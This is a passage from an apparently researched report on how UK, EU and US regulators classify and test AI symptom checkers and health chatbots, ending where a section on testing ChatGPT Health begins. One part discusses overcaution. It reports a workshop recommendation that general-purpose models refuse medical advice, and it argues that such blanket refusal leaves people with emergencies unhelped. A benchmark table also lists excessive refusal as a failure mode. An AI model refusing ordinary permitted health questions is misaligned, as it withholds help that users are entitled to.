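British reform could leave part of this problem in place. The MHRA's draft requirements of May 2026 were the biggest update to the device regulations since Brexit. HSJ (2026) reported that critics in the sector called them "a disgrace". Under the draft, software that diagnoses a condition could face more scrutiny than software that treats one. A chatbot that treats people with severe mental illness could be in the same class as a walking stick, and the company that makes it could certify it without outside review.

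### Rule 11

The European Union, by contrast, classifies software under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software falls into Class IIa if it is meant to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, whether or not it diagnoses directly. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in Class I, except for some that monitors the body.

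Read literally, Rule 11 could put almost any triage software in Class III, because bad advice about chest pain can cause death. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (2019) softens this by making the class also depend on how much the software contributes to the decision.

| What the software's output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
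| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives the patient's management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs the patient's management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A symptom checker that sends people with possible heart attacks to hospital might reasonably belong in the middle row, which would make it Class IIb. Its maker could claim Class IIa by arguing that it only informs users, who make their own decisions. Both classes are above Class I, so an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the maker's quality system and evidence before the product goes on sale. The maker must also update its safety report at least every two years for Class IIa and at least every year for Class IIb.

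Review by a notified body would have given someone outside Babylon the right to ask why doctors had typed in the test cases. It might not have found that the checker gave men and women different answers, since a notified body reviews the maker's evidence and does not run thousands of conversations itself. The EU began applying Rule 11 after Britain had left, so the rule did not affect Babylon at home, and the same checker can be Class I in Britain and Class IIa in the EU.

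Many products in the EU have yet to go through the process. Software that was legally in Class I before May 2021 can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its maker applied for review in time and does not significantly change its design or purpose. The transition keeps useful products available while they await review by a notified body, but it also gives makers a reason not to improve old checkers.

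The EU may now loosen the rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the device regulations, partly to simplify them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes the amendment as sweeping. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the proposal includes a more "proportionate" way to classify software. Depending on the final wording, some software could return to a lower class.

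### When the maker disclaims a medical purpose

Rule 11 raises the risk class of a product that is already a medical device. It does not apply to a product whose maker says it has no medical purpose, as OpenAI did when it described ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

Basing the law on the maker's intention makes some sense. If it depended on use instead, a kitchen scale would become a medical device when a diabetic weighed pasta on it, and so would a search engine when someone looked up a rash. A maker cannot always avoid regulation by adding a disclaimer. Under the MHRA's general guidance on software, the statement "this product is not a medical device" is unacceptable if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Babylon could hardly have denied that it intended its software to check symptoms.

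The maker of a general-purpose model doesn't need to make medical claims, because people will ask about their symptoms anyway. OpenAI knows they do and publishes how many. But a company can know about a use without stating it as a purpose, and the legal test was designed for products that people would not buy unless the maker said what they were for.

The MHRA has been looking at this problem in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works with developers to see how current rules perform in practice. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes those rules as designed for traditional medical technologies. In February 2026, the Airlock held a workshop on intended purpose with people from companies, the NHS, universities and patient groups. All the products they discussed used large language models. Their conclusions are not MHRA policy, but they show where people who work with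 the rules think the rules fail.

The first difficulty was that whether advice counts as medical can depend on context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but the delegates thought it could become medical advice if the user was taking medication for obesity. They picked out words in a manufacturer's statement that suggest a medical purpose, such as "assess", "diagnose" and "screen", but warned that single words could not settle the matter. Such a list helps honest companies classify their products, but less honest ones can use it to see which words to avoid.

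The delegates then considered the wording of the model's answers. They thought that "You have this disease" would probably make the software a device, whatever the disclaimer, but that "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This was arguably too lenient, since a frightened person may act on the second wording as readily as on the first. Under existing guidance, an indicative diagnosis can amount to direct diagnosis for a lay user, but that guidance applies only once the software counts as a device. A chatbot whose answers are all hedged could fall outside the definition and so avoid the stricter rule.

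Numan, a British digital health company, wanted its AI coach, Nu, to explain users' own blood test results, which is a better sign of a medical purpose. Nu is currently a wellness product, but delegates thought it might approach the legal boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT would also be close to the boundary if OpenAI gave British users the medical records feature it offers Americans, however OpenAI described ChatGPT.

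According to the MHRA, the delegates agreed that whether a product qualifies as a device should ultimately depend on what it does and the risks it poses. They also suggested that makers build in technical limits, such as disabling diagnostic answers in a tool that is not for clinical use. But a company that restricts its product may lose users to a general-purpose model without such limits. The delegates therefore strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources.

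That recommendation would have suited the regulated companies present, and it is hard to defend as it stands. A general-purpose model that refuses to discuss chest pain under-triages everyone with a heart attack who would have followed its advice to call an ambulance. Refusal would also send people back to web searches or their own judgement, and the laypeople in the review by Kopka and colleagues chose the right level of care only about half the time. The delegates' more modest proposals would do users less harm. A maker could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why its product is not a device and how it prevents the product from drifting into medical uses. Light oversight could also track non-device products that affect people's health, without requiring the full quality system that device makers need. At present the MHRA could not enforce a Disqualification Statement, because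 the product would be outside its remit.

### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA created the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gives independent advice. Part of its mission, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), was to support the government's ambition of making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. Almost three-quarters of respondents to its call for evidence did not think the existing framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. These respondents are not a cross-section of the public, but many know the system well.

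The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It found that many AI products are self-declared as Class I, which limits understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some may need more than self-registration before use. It wanted a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I. These concerns are close to what Watkins's complaints had exposed, though the Commission also wanted to keep requirements light for low-risk products.

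New AI models could also receive authorisation in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the idea to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation only after its maker had shown that it was safe in practice. HTN adds that early use could take place with healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI.

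Staged authorisation resembles the sequence of tests that Fraser and colleagues called for in 2018. It would fit the AI triage tool in the NHS App, which NHS England controls and plans to introduce gradually. But a stage protects patients only if a bad result can delay the next one, and bad results from the NHS 111 pilots could not delay the next stage. Staged authorisation fits ChatGPT less well, because hundreds of millions of people already use it without a clinician supervising.

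The Commission wants makers to report more regularly on how their devices perform once in use, including when performance gets worse. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes a further recommendation for "appropriate version control", so that regulators can identify exactly which version of a device is in use. Anyone who tested Babylon's chatbot in March could not be sure that patients were using the same software in April. With version records, an investigator could connect an error to the model that produced it, and researchers could tell whether a product's advice had become less cautious over time.

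The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients, clinicians and others report suspected side effects of medicines and incidents with medical devices to the MHRA. Respondents to the call for evidence told the Commission that incidents were under-reported and that people did not know about the scheme, according to HTN (2026). Better publicity would help make the scheme known, but under-reporting is harder to fix for triage software, because a patient may never connect a slow recovery with an app's advice unless a doctor asks about it. The public would also be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. They would need figures on use as well, because a widely used checker would collect more reports than an obscure one even if it were safer.

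The Commission proposes stronger enforcement powers, including fines, against makers that break the rules. These could matter more for software than for many other devices. Withdrawing a popular triage app may leave its users without advice, so a regulator that can only warn or withdraw may hesitate to do either. A fine would give it an intermediate penalty. The regulator would still need to detect the breach, so the performance reports are probably the more important change.

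These measures concern medical devices and the companies that make them. The MHRA's announcement of the recommendations mostly concerns AI in NHS care and does not mention general-purpose chatbots that people consult on their own. The Commission had said in its earlier *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* that governance, oversight or training might address some concerns better than national regulation. That may be true of a hospital that buys an AI tool and can train its staff, but nobody trains people who use ChatGPT on their own phones.

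The recommendations could still affect him indirectly. Robinson quotes a recommendation that the MHRA consider a "function-based approach" to software and AI-enabled medical devices. If the MHRA applied this only to products that already count as devices, it could regulate the riskier functions of a complex device more strictly than the rest, but ChatGPT would still not be regulated as a device. If it also used a product's functions to decide what counts as a device, as the Airlock delegates wanted, it could treat a chatbot's triage as a medical function without regulating other functions, such as writing poems or making spreadsheets. The second approach would probably require a change to the legal definition of a device, which currently depends on what the maker says about the product.

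The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. This committed the government to a general direction more than to specific rules. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that the MHRA opened applications the same day for a third phase of the AI Airlock, focused on monitoring devices after release. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices. The government is still exploring staged authorisation.

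The MHRA will not begin consulting on which AI products count as devices, and in which class, until 2027. Companies with regulated products will have good reason to argue for a definition broad enough to cover their unregulated competitors, and the makers of general-purpose models will have good reason to oppose it. Meanwhile, someone in Britain who gets dangerous triage advice from a chatbot can complain to its maker, but unless the chatbot counts as a device, device law does not require the maker to investigate the complaint, look for similar cases or tell the MHRA.

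## The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for health software

American law already does part of what the British commission proposed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, decides separately for each software function whether it counts as a device. In principle, the FDA could therefore regulate a general-purpose model's triage without regulating its other functions. So far it has not regulated such models, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority.

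A chatbot built only for triage, which asks about symptoms and tells users whether to go to hospital, is a harder case. If an American company launched one, several legal tests would determine whether the FDA would review it before the man with the tight chest could use it.

### Intended use

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. A company that advertises its chatbot as a way to find out whether chest pain needs hospital care has stated such an intention. The same test applies whatever technology the product uses. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, quotes a statement that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

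The FDA can infer a maker's intention from advertising, design and the circumstances of sale, so a disclaimer does not settle what the maker intends. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, advises companies to consider the answers a tool will realistically give as well as the claims they make for it. The maker of a product that only does triage therefore has little room to deny a medical purpose. The maker of a general-purpose model has more room, because most of what it advertises is unrelated to disease. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health uses the statute's vocabulary.

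### Why the decision-support exclusion stops at professionals

In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a device by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes several kinds of software, such as electronic patient records and administrative systems. The most promising exclusion for a company offering consumer AI health advice is the one for clinical decision support, which FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet all four of the exclusion's criteria to qualify.

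| The software must | Does the hospital chatbot meet this? |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace | Yes, if users only type in their symptoms |
| Display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms or guidelines | Probably |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | No |
| Let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | No |

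The third criterion is decisive because the full guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), states that functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

The exclusion is based on the assumption that a qualified person can check the software's advice before it reaches the patient. A cardiologist who sees a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, along with the guidelines behind it, can reject the first suggestion. If the chatbot tells the man with the tight chest that his symptoms fit acid reflux, he can read its reasons, but he may not know that it should have asked about pain in his arm.

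The FDA counts people as professionals only if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to provide health care. A lay call handler would not qualify, so American law would probably treat NHS Pathways as a device whenever a lay handler used it.

Putting a nurse between the chatbot and the patient would probably not exempt the company's software from regulation in emergencies. The FDA thinks that a professional making a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. People also rely too heavily on automated advice when they have to act fast. The FDA's examples of regulated software therefore include an alarm that warns a clinician of possible sepsis, and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. A program that helps a nurse decide who needs an ambulance would probably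 be regulated too, although one that lists cholesterol drugs for a doctor can be exempt.

### Wellness and enforcement discretion

Section 520(o) also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also has a separate policy of leaving low-risk "general wellness" products alone. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, list the conditions under which a wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose can count as a wellness product. One condition is that its outputs must not prompt or guide specific clinical action, and a chatbot does this when it tells someone to go to hospital.

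The wearable may tell its user that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but it must not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. The same wording would be useless for triage, because a person could not tell from it whether to call an ambulance or book an appointment for next week.

Companies that avoid giving such advice can add generative AI without review. Dexcom did so in 2024 with a feature that gives personalised wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. According to MedTech Dive, the company said the feature did not require a submission to the FDA.

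The company with the hospital chatbot might do better with enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce device requirements on a product that may legally be a device. The FDA's policy on device software and mobile medical apps has long included simple symptom checkers in this category. One example is an app that works through a checklist of common symptoms, then suggests possible conditions and when to see a doctor. Another is an app that uses a questionnaire to recommend the most suitable type of health facility, which is a form of remote triage.

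An American symptom checker of this kind has fewer enforceable duties than Babylon had in Britain, because the FDA generally does not intend to enforce any medical device requirements on it, including those that apply after release.

It is unclear whether the policy covers a chatbot built on a language model. The company that makes it could argue that it asks about symptoms and recommends a place of care, as the listed apps do. But the policy's examples describe checklists and questionnaires, whose questions an outsider can read in advance. A language model generates its questions during the conversation, and may also interpret a blood test or suggest stopping a medicine. The FDA justifies its discretion by the products' low risk, and that reasoning is hard to apply to advice about a possible heart attack, even from a questionnaire.

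A company that relies on enforcement discretion is also relying on a policy that the FDA can withdraw without going back to Congress.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its decision-support guidance and its wellness policy without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

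| Product | Earlier position | Position from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a professional a single recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Software that gives a professional a risk score | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as one for future cardiovascular events |
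| Explaining to professionals how the software works | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user can be enough |
| A wearable that estimates blood pressure for wellness | The FDA had told one maker, WHOOP, that it was a device | Can be a wellness product under certain conditions |
| Software that advises patients or caregivers | A device, subject to older policies | No change |

The decision-support guidance relaxes the rules only for software used by professionals. The new discretion for single recommendations does not cover the company's chatbot, which advises patients and so fails another of the criteria. Even for professionals, the FDA still intends to regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which is roughly what triage of chest pain tries to do. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* confirms that the guidance does not supersede the FDA's policies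 on software that advises patients or caregivers. The FDA issued a second version of the guidance on 29 January with only a minor correction.

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed overall. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift, since many existing policies remained. Gonzalez and Newberger saw a push towards deregulation and asked whether the FDA had to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Their view has some merit for wearables and some professional tools, but for triage chatbots that advise the public, the guidance changed neither the legal definition nor the uncertainty about enforcement discretion.

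### The routes to market

If the FDA does enforce the rules, the company needs a route to market. The FDA sorts devices into Classes I, II and III, from low to high risk, and most Class I devices need no review before sale. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually file a 510(k) notification showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no equivalent, its maker can ask the FDA to create a new category for it through a "De Novo" request. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

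The 510(k) has been the main route for medical AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. MedTech Dive later reported more than 1,500, and a government spokesperson told the publication that none was a generative AI device.

Innolitics disagrees about one product, reporting that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow language-model function made by UpDoc, which follows up patients between visits under a clinician's supervision. But Innolitics also describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the dispute may be about what counts as generative AI. Either way, the clearance is a poor precedent for triage of the general public, because UpDoc's patients already have a clinician.

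A company could copy this design, using a language model only to conduct the conversation and a fixed protocol to choose the disposition. It might then find an equivalent product for a 510(k), and outsiders could at least inspect the protocol. If the model itself decided who should go to hospital, the company would more likely need a De Novo request. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Once the first company had paid for the original evidence and succeeded, its competitors could use the 510(k) route by claiming equivalence to its product.

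The FDA has also created a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts selected companies from the requirement for prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through telephone calls with an AI voice agent. Like the staged authorisation proposed in Britain, the pilot lets companies gather evidence about a product while patients are already using it, so patients depend on someone watching the early results closely.

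### The international risk grid

American medical device classes were not designed for software. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid that sorts "software as a medical device" into four categories, from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest risk).

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
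|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

European guidance adapted this grid into its table of classes for Rule 11. The FDA refers makers to the grid to help them think about risk, but US classification and the choice of regulatory route still follow the statute.

The grid is awkward for makers of triage software because choosing a row requires knowing how serious the patient's condition is, which is what triage is supposed to find out. The users of a chatbot open to anyone will have conditions from every row, so its maker has to plan for the most serious one it is likely to see. For the hospital chatbot, that would be a critical condition, which puts the software in Category III if it drives the user's decision and Category II if it only informs it. The forum also advised treating a serious condition as critical when lay people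 use the software without a professional's support.

### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to an authorised device can require a new submission, which would be impractical for a chatbot whose maker updates it every few weeks. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

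For example, the company might plan to retrain its model every three months and release the new version only if it sent at least 95% of emergencies in a test set to hospital. A model could pass that test by sending everybody to hospital, so the plan would also need a limit on over-triage. Otherwise, each update could change the balance between over-triage and under-triage without any outside review, as may have happened with the symptom checkers tested in 2015 and 2020.

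Such plans work best when the maker controls the changes. Many health products use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies, and the supplier may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The maker cannot describe an update in advance if it does not know the update is coming. Innolitics has proposed rerunning tests every night to detect unannounced changes. A contract that let the maker keep using a fixed version would also help, at least until the supplier retired that version.

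### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in how the agency regulates these devices, and sets no expectations for the evidence that makers submit. The agency also took no position on whether it has the legal authority to act on the paper's ideas.

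The paper suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving non-directive information to directing someone's action, acting under supervision, and acting on its own. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department is high risk, although the software only gives advice in both cases. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that independently ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

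These axes suit triage better than the international grid does. A maker can consider what would happen if the chatbot wrongly told a user to stay at home, even without knowing the user's condition. The FDA is also considering both under-triage and over-triage for tools that tell people to seek more urgent care. Hall Render's summary lists a gradual loss of trust among the harms of over-triage. This affects safety because a user who has made two unnecessary trips to hospital may ignore the third warning.

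The FDA's older enforcement policy lists apps that ask about symptoms and recommend a type of facility among the products for which the agency generally does not enforce its device rules, yet the new framework in its discussion paper would place advice about chest pain among the higher risks. The FDA has not reconciled the two. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency did not explain which generative AI functions are devices or which would benefit from enforcement discretion.

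### "Talk to your doctor"

The FDA suggested that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. If the chatbot tells the man that he probably has reflux, should take an antacid and should talk to his doctor if it continues, he will reasonably stay home tonight. Makers could not fix this by avoiding words such as "recommend" and "should" either, because an answer can become more directive just by being more specific or personal.

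This approach is sounder than that of the delegates at the British AI Airlock workshop, who gave more weight to whether an answer was hedged. But the FDA was considering how risky a product is once it legally counts as a device, while the delegates were considering whether it counts as one. If a general-purpose model remains outside the definition, its maker can still put "talk to your doctor" under every answer without the FDA assessing how directive the advice is.

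Conversations add another difficulty because they can change in subject and urgency. A user may begin by asking what causes heartburn and, six messages later, ask whether to wake his wife and drive to hospital. A test that scored only first replies would miss much of this drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering such drift, and whether tools for patients carry greater risks because patients are less able to judge an answer's reliability.

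### Testing software as if it were a clinician

Makers have usually tested device software on a representative sample of what users might enter. The FDA wrote that for generative AI, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this approach (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It therefore asked whether it could assess the competency of these devices in a way loosely modelled on how clinicians train and qualify, with standard tests followed by confirmation in realistic practice.

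The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test cases through the product. The tests would use the version that users receive, because poor instructions or a badly designed screen can make a safe foundation model unsafe. Innolitics lists ten elements the benchmarks could cover, and several correspond to known failures in triage.

| Proposed element | What testers would look for | Earlier failure it might have caught |
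|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, under-triage and over-triage | Symptom checkers that missed one emergency in five in 2015 |
| Gathering information | Too few follow-up questions, or settling on an answer too early | Dutch staff who asked about a fifth of the required questions |
| Reliability | Different answers when the same symptoms come in other words or another order | NHS call handlers who had to pick one main symptom |
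| Performance in subgroups | Worse answers for some groups of users | Babylon's different answers for men and women with chest pain |
| Keeping to its purpose | Giving in to manipulation, but also refusing too often | None, since telephone services rarely refuse to discuss symptoms |

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test whether good benchmark results hold up with real people. The FDA described five methods, which Innolitics ranks by rigour and patient exposure. The maker could run the product on past patients' records, or alongside a live service without letting its advice affect care. The maker could also use actors posing as patients, as researchers did in the Dutch calls. Clinicians could judge how the product handles real cases, or the maker could run a prospective clinical study, which the FDA does not think every device would need.

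The silent trial looks particularly useful for triage. A nurse line could feed its calls to the chatbot, record what it would have advised and later compare the nurse's and the chatbot's dispositions with hospital records. Callers would not receive the chatbot's advice, so it could not harm them. Such a trial would still leave out the difficulty that critics identified in Babylon's study, because a nurse would have drawn out the symptoms. Researchers would eventually need to test the chatbot with frightened people typing for themselves.

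The size of these studies is another problem, and the FDA asked for advice on it. If a chatbot handles 300 emergencies without missing one, there is about 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. If 3% of contacts are emergencies, a maker would need about 10,000 real conversations to find 300. Benchmarks can supply that many in an afternoon, so makers will probably rely on benchmarks for rare dangers and on clinical confirmation for common ones.

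The FDA also has to choose what to compare the product with. It suggested two possible benchmarks, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. These could differ considerably for triage. Clinicians on the English line varied so widely that a chatbot could match the median and still be much worse than the best nurses there. A panel with unlimited time, however, would set a standard that few working nurses meet.

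In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz also argues that the FDA should first have addressed how a maker decides what its product must achieve before writing the tests. Triage has this gap, since few bodies have set an acceptable balance between over-triage and under-triage, and a benchmark cannot supply one.

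### Less evidence before release, more after it

The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might periodically repeat the benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. The agency also asked whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though those systems would need testing too.

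Innolitics has campaigned for the exchange since 2024. It argues that a study done months before launch captures only one version of a product in one population, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product and its users change. Innolitics sells its services to these companies, but its point that a study captures only one version is good.

Whether the exchange would protect patients depends on what the monitoring can detect. Repeating the benchmarks can show that a model has got worse, but it will miss any danger that the original tests left out. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations can spot bad questions and reckless advice, but they will not learn that a user with apparently mild symptoms died the next morning unless someone links the conversation to a medical record or tries to contact the user afterwards. NHS 111 struggled with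 this follow-up even though it had recordings, callers' identities and a single national health service.

Lenz says the FDA has suggested filling gaps with evidence collected after a product's release but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do so. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards for AI are looser than they should be. If both are right, the FDA would need to strengthen monitoring before it could safely relax other requirements. It would also have to decide who does the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's summary lists clinicians, health institutions and professional societies as possible participants alongside makers, but none of them is present when someone uses a chatbot alone at home.

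### Confidential files on foundation models

A company that builds a triage chatbot on another company's model may know little about how the supplier trained it. The FDA proposed letting suppliers give the agency a confidential file on each model. Hall Render's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known ways it fails, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the file's contents.

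In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a system for drugs in which the maker of a gel capsule can show its recipe to the FDA without showing it to the company that fills the capsule. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

Under this arrangement, if OpenAI filed details of a model that a small company used in a regulated triage app, the FDA could examine the model's medical failures when it reviewed the app. But far more people would ask the same model about their symptoms in ChatGPT, without FDA review. OpenAI would also have little reason to file unless enough device makers demanded it. The FDA recognised that incentives were limited and asked what would make the files useful.

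### What the comments disputed

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) says they came from patients, healthcare providers and device firms. Few participants in this debate oppose basing the rules on risk. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, and most device companies could agree with that. Participants disagree about which products are risky and how the rules should treat them.

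The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes as a guide to managing risk and deciding how much evidence a maker needs. But the Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, does not want a product's position on the grid to determine its legal class or route to market. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risks. Babylon's route into the lowest British class supports that warning. The Chamber proposes clear criteria with worked examples, which should count the harms of both under-triage and over-triage.

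The Chamber's objection to presuming that patient-facing software is riskier is less convincing for triage. The Chamber contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication, but the first axis already accounts for that difference in risk. When two tools give the same urgent advice, the one that gives it to a patient is generally more dangerous, because no professional will catch a mistake before the patient acts on it.

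The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it might imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer to test whether a device performs specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. In practice, such tests would be close to the FDA's own benchmarks. But the public might take a certificate of competency to mean that a chatbot is as good as a doctor at everything.

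Patient advocates have pressed the FDA about chatbots that are not marketed for health, which the discussion paper did not address. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. Owens considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous health uses of generative AI. Such oversight would cover the products that most people use, but it would probably require Congress to change the definition of a device, or the FDA to read "intended use" much more broadly than it has.

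Developers differ on how urgently they need new rules. In the same article, the head of Aidoc, which makes AI for radiology, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of regulations. Some states have already begun to legislate, for example on AI that poses as a clinician.

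*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device makers' lobby AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. The FDA separately asked how to monitor medical AI in use and received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and companies wanted the FDA to keep its existing framework.

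### Since the comments closed

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. At a conference in Boston that month, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. In early November, Reuter reported that the FDA planned to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices, but the agency has not committed to any of the paper's proposals.

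A formal policy may take a long time. Covington's lawyers recall that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It authorised the first change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. The rules for triage chatbots could develop in the same way, and the first company to seek authorisation would then negotiate the tests that later ones have to pass. Makers of general-purpose models could observe this process without taking part, since they do not need authorisation as long as the FDA does not treat their products as devices.

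## ChatGPT Health and the tests of consumer AI advice

As with Babylon, the public learns how well chatbots triage from the makers' own tests and from outsiders who try the products after release. Seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers reported that it had under-triaged half of the emergencies they gave it. The figure is correct, but it is based on two medical conditions, and its meaning is disputed.

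### From a separate space to all of ChatGPT

ChatGPT Health opened on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users could connect Apple Health, MyFitnessPal and other apps, and Americans could add their medical records. OpenAI started with a small group from a waiting list and excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT Health as help with everyday questions, such as what a test result means or what to ask at an appointment, and said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. But in the same announcement, it credited more than 260 doctors with shaping "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is a form of triage.

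On 23 July OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Health to all American adults, including free users. Users no longer have to enter a separate health space, because ChatGPT can now draw on their connected records in any conversation with their permission. OpenAI made this change after finding that people with early access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. A test of the space alone would have missed most of what those people asked, and a regulator examining the health product would now have trouble deciding which conversations to include.

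The models changed too. The version researchers tested in January ran on a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. By July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Mount Sinai test

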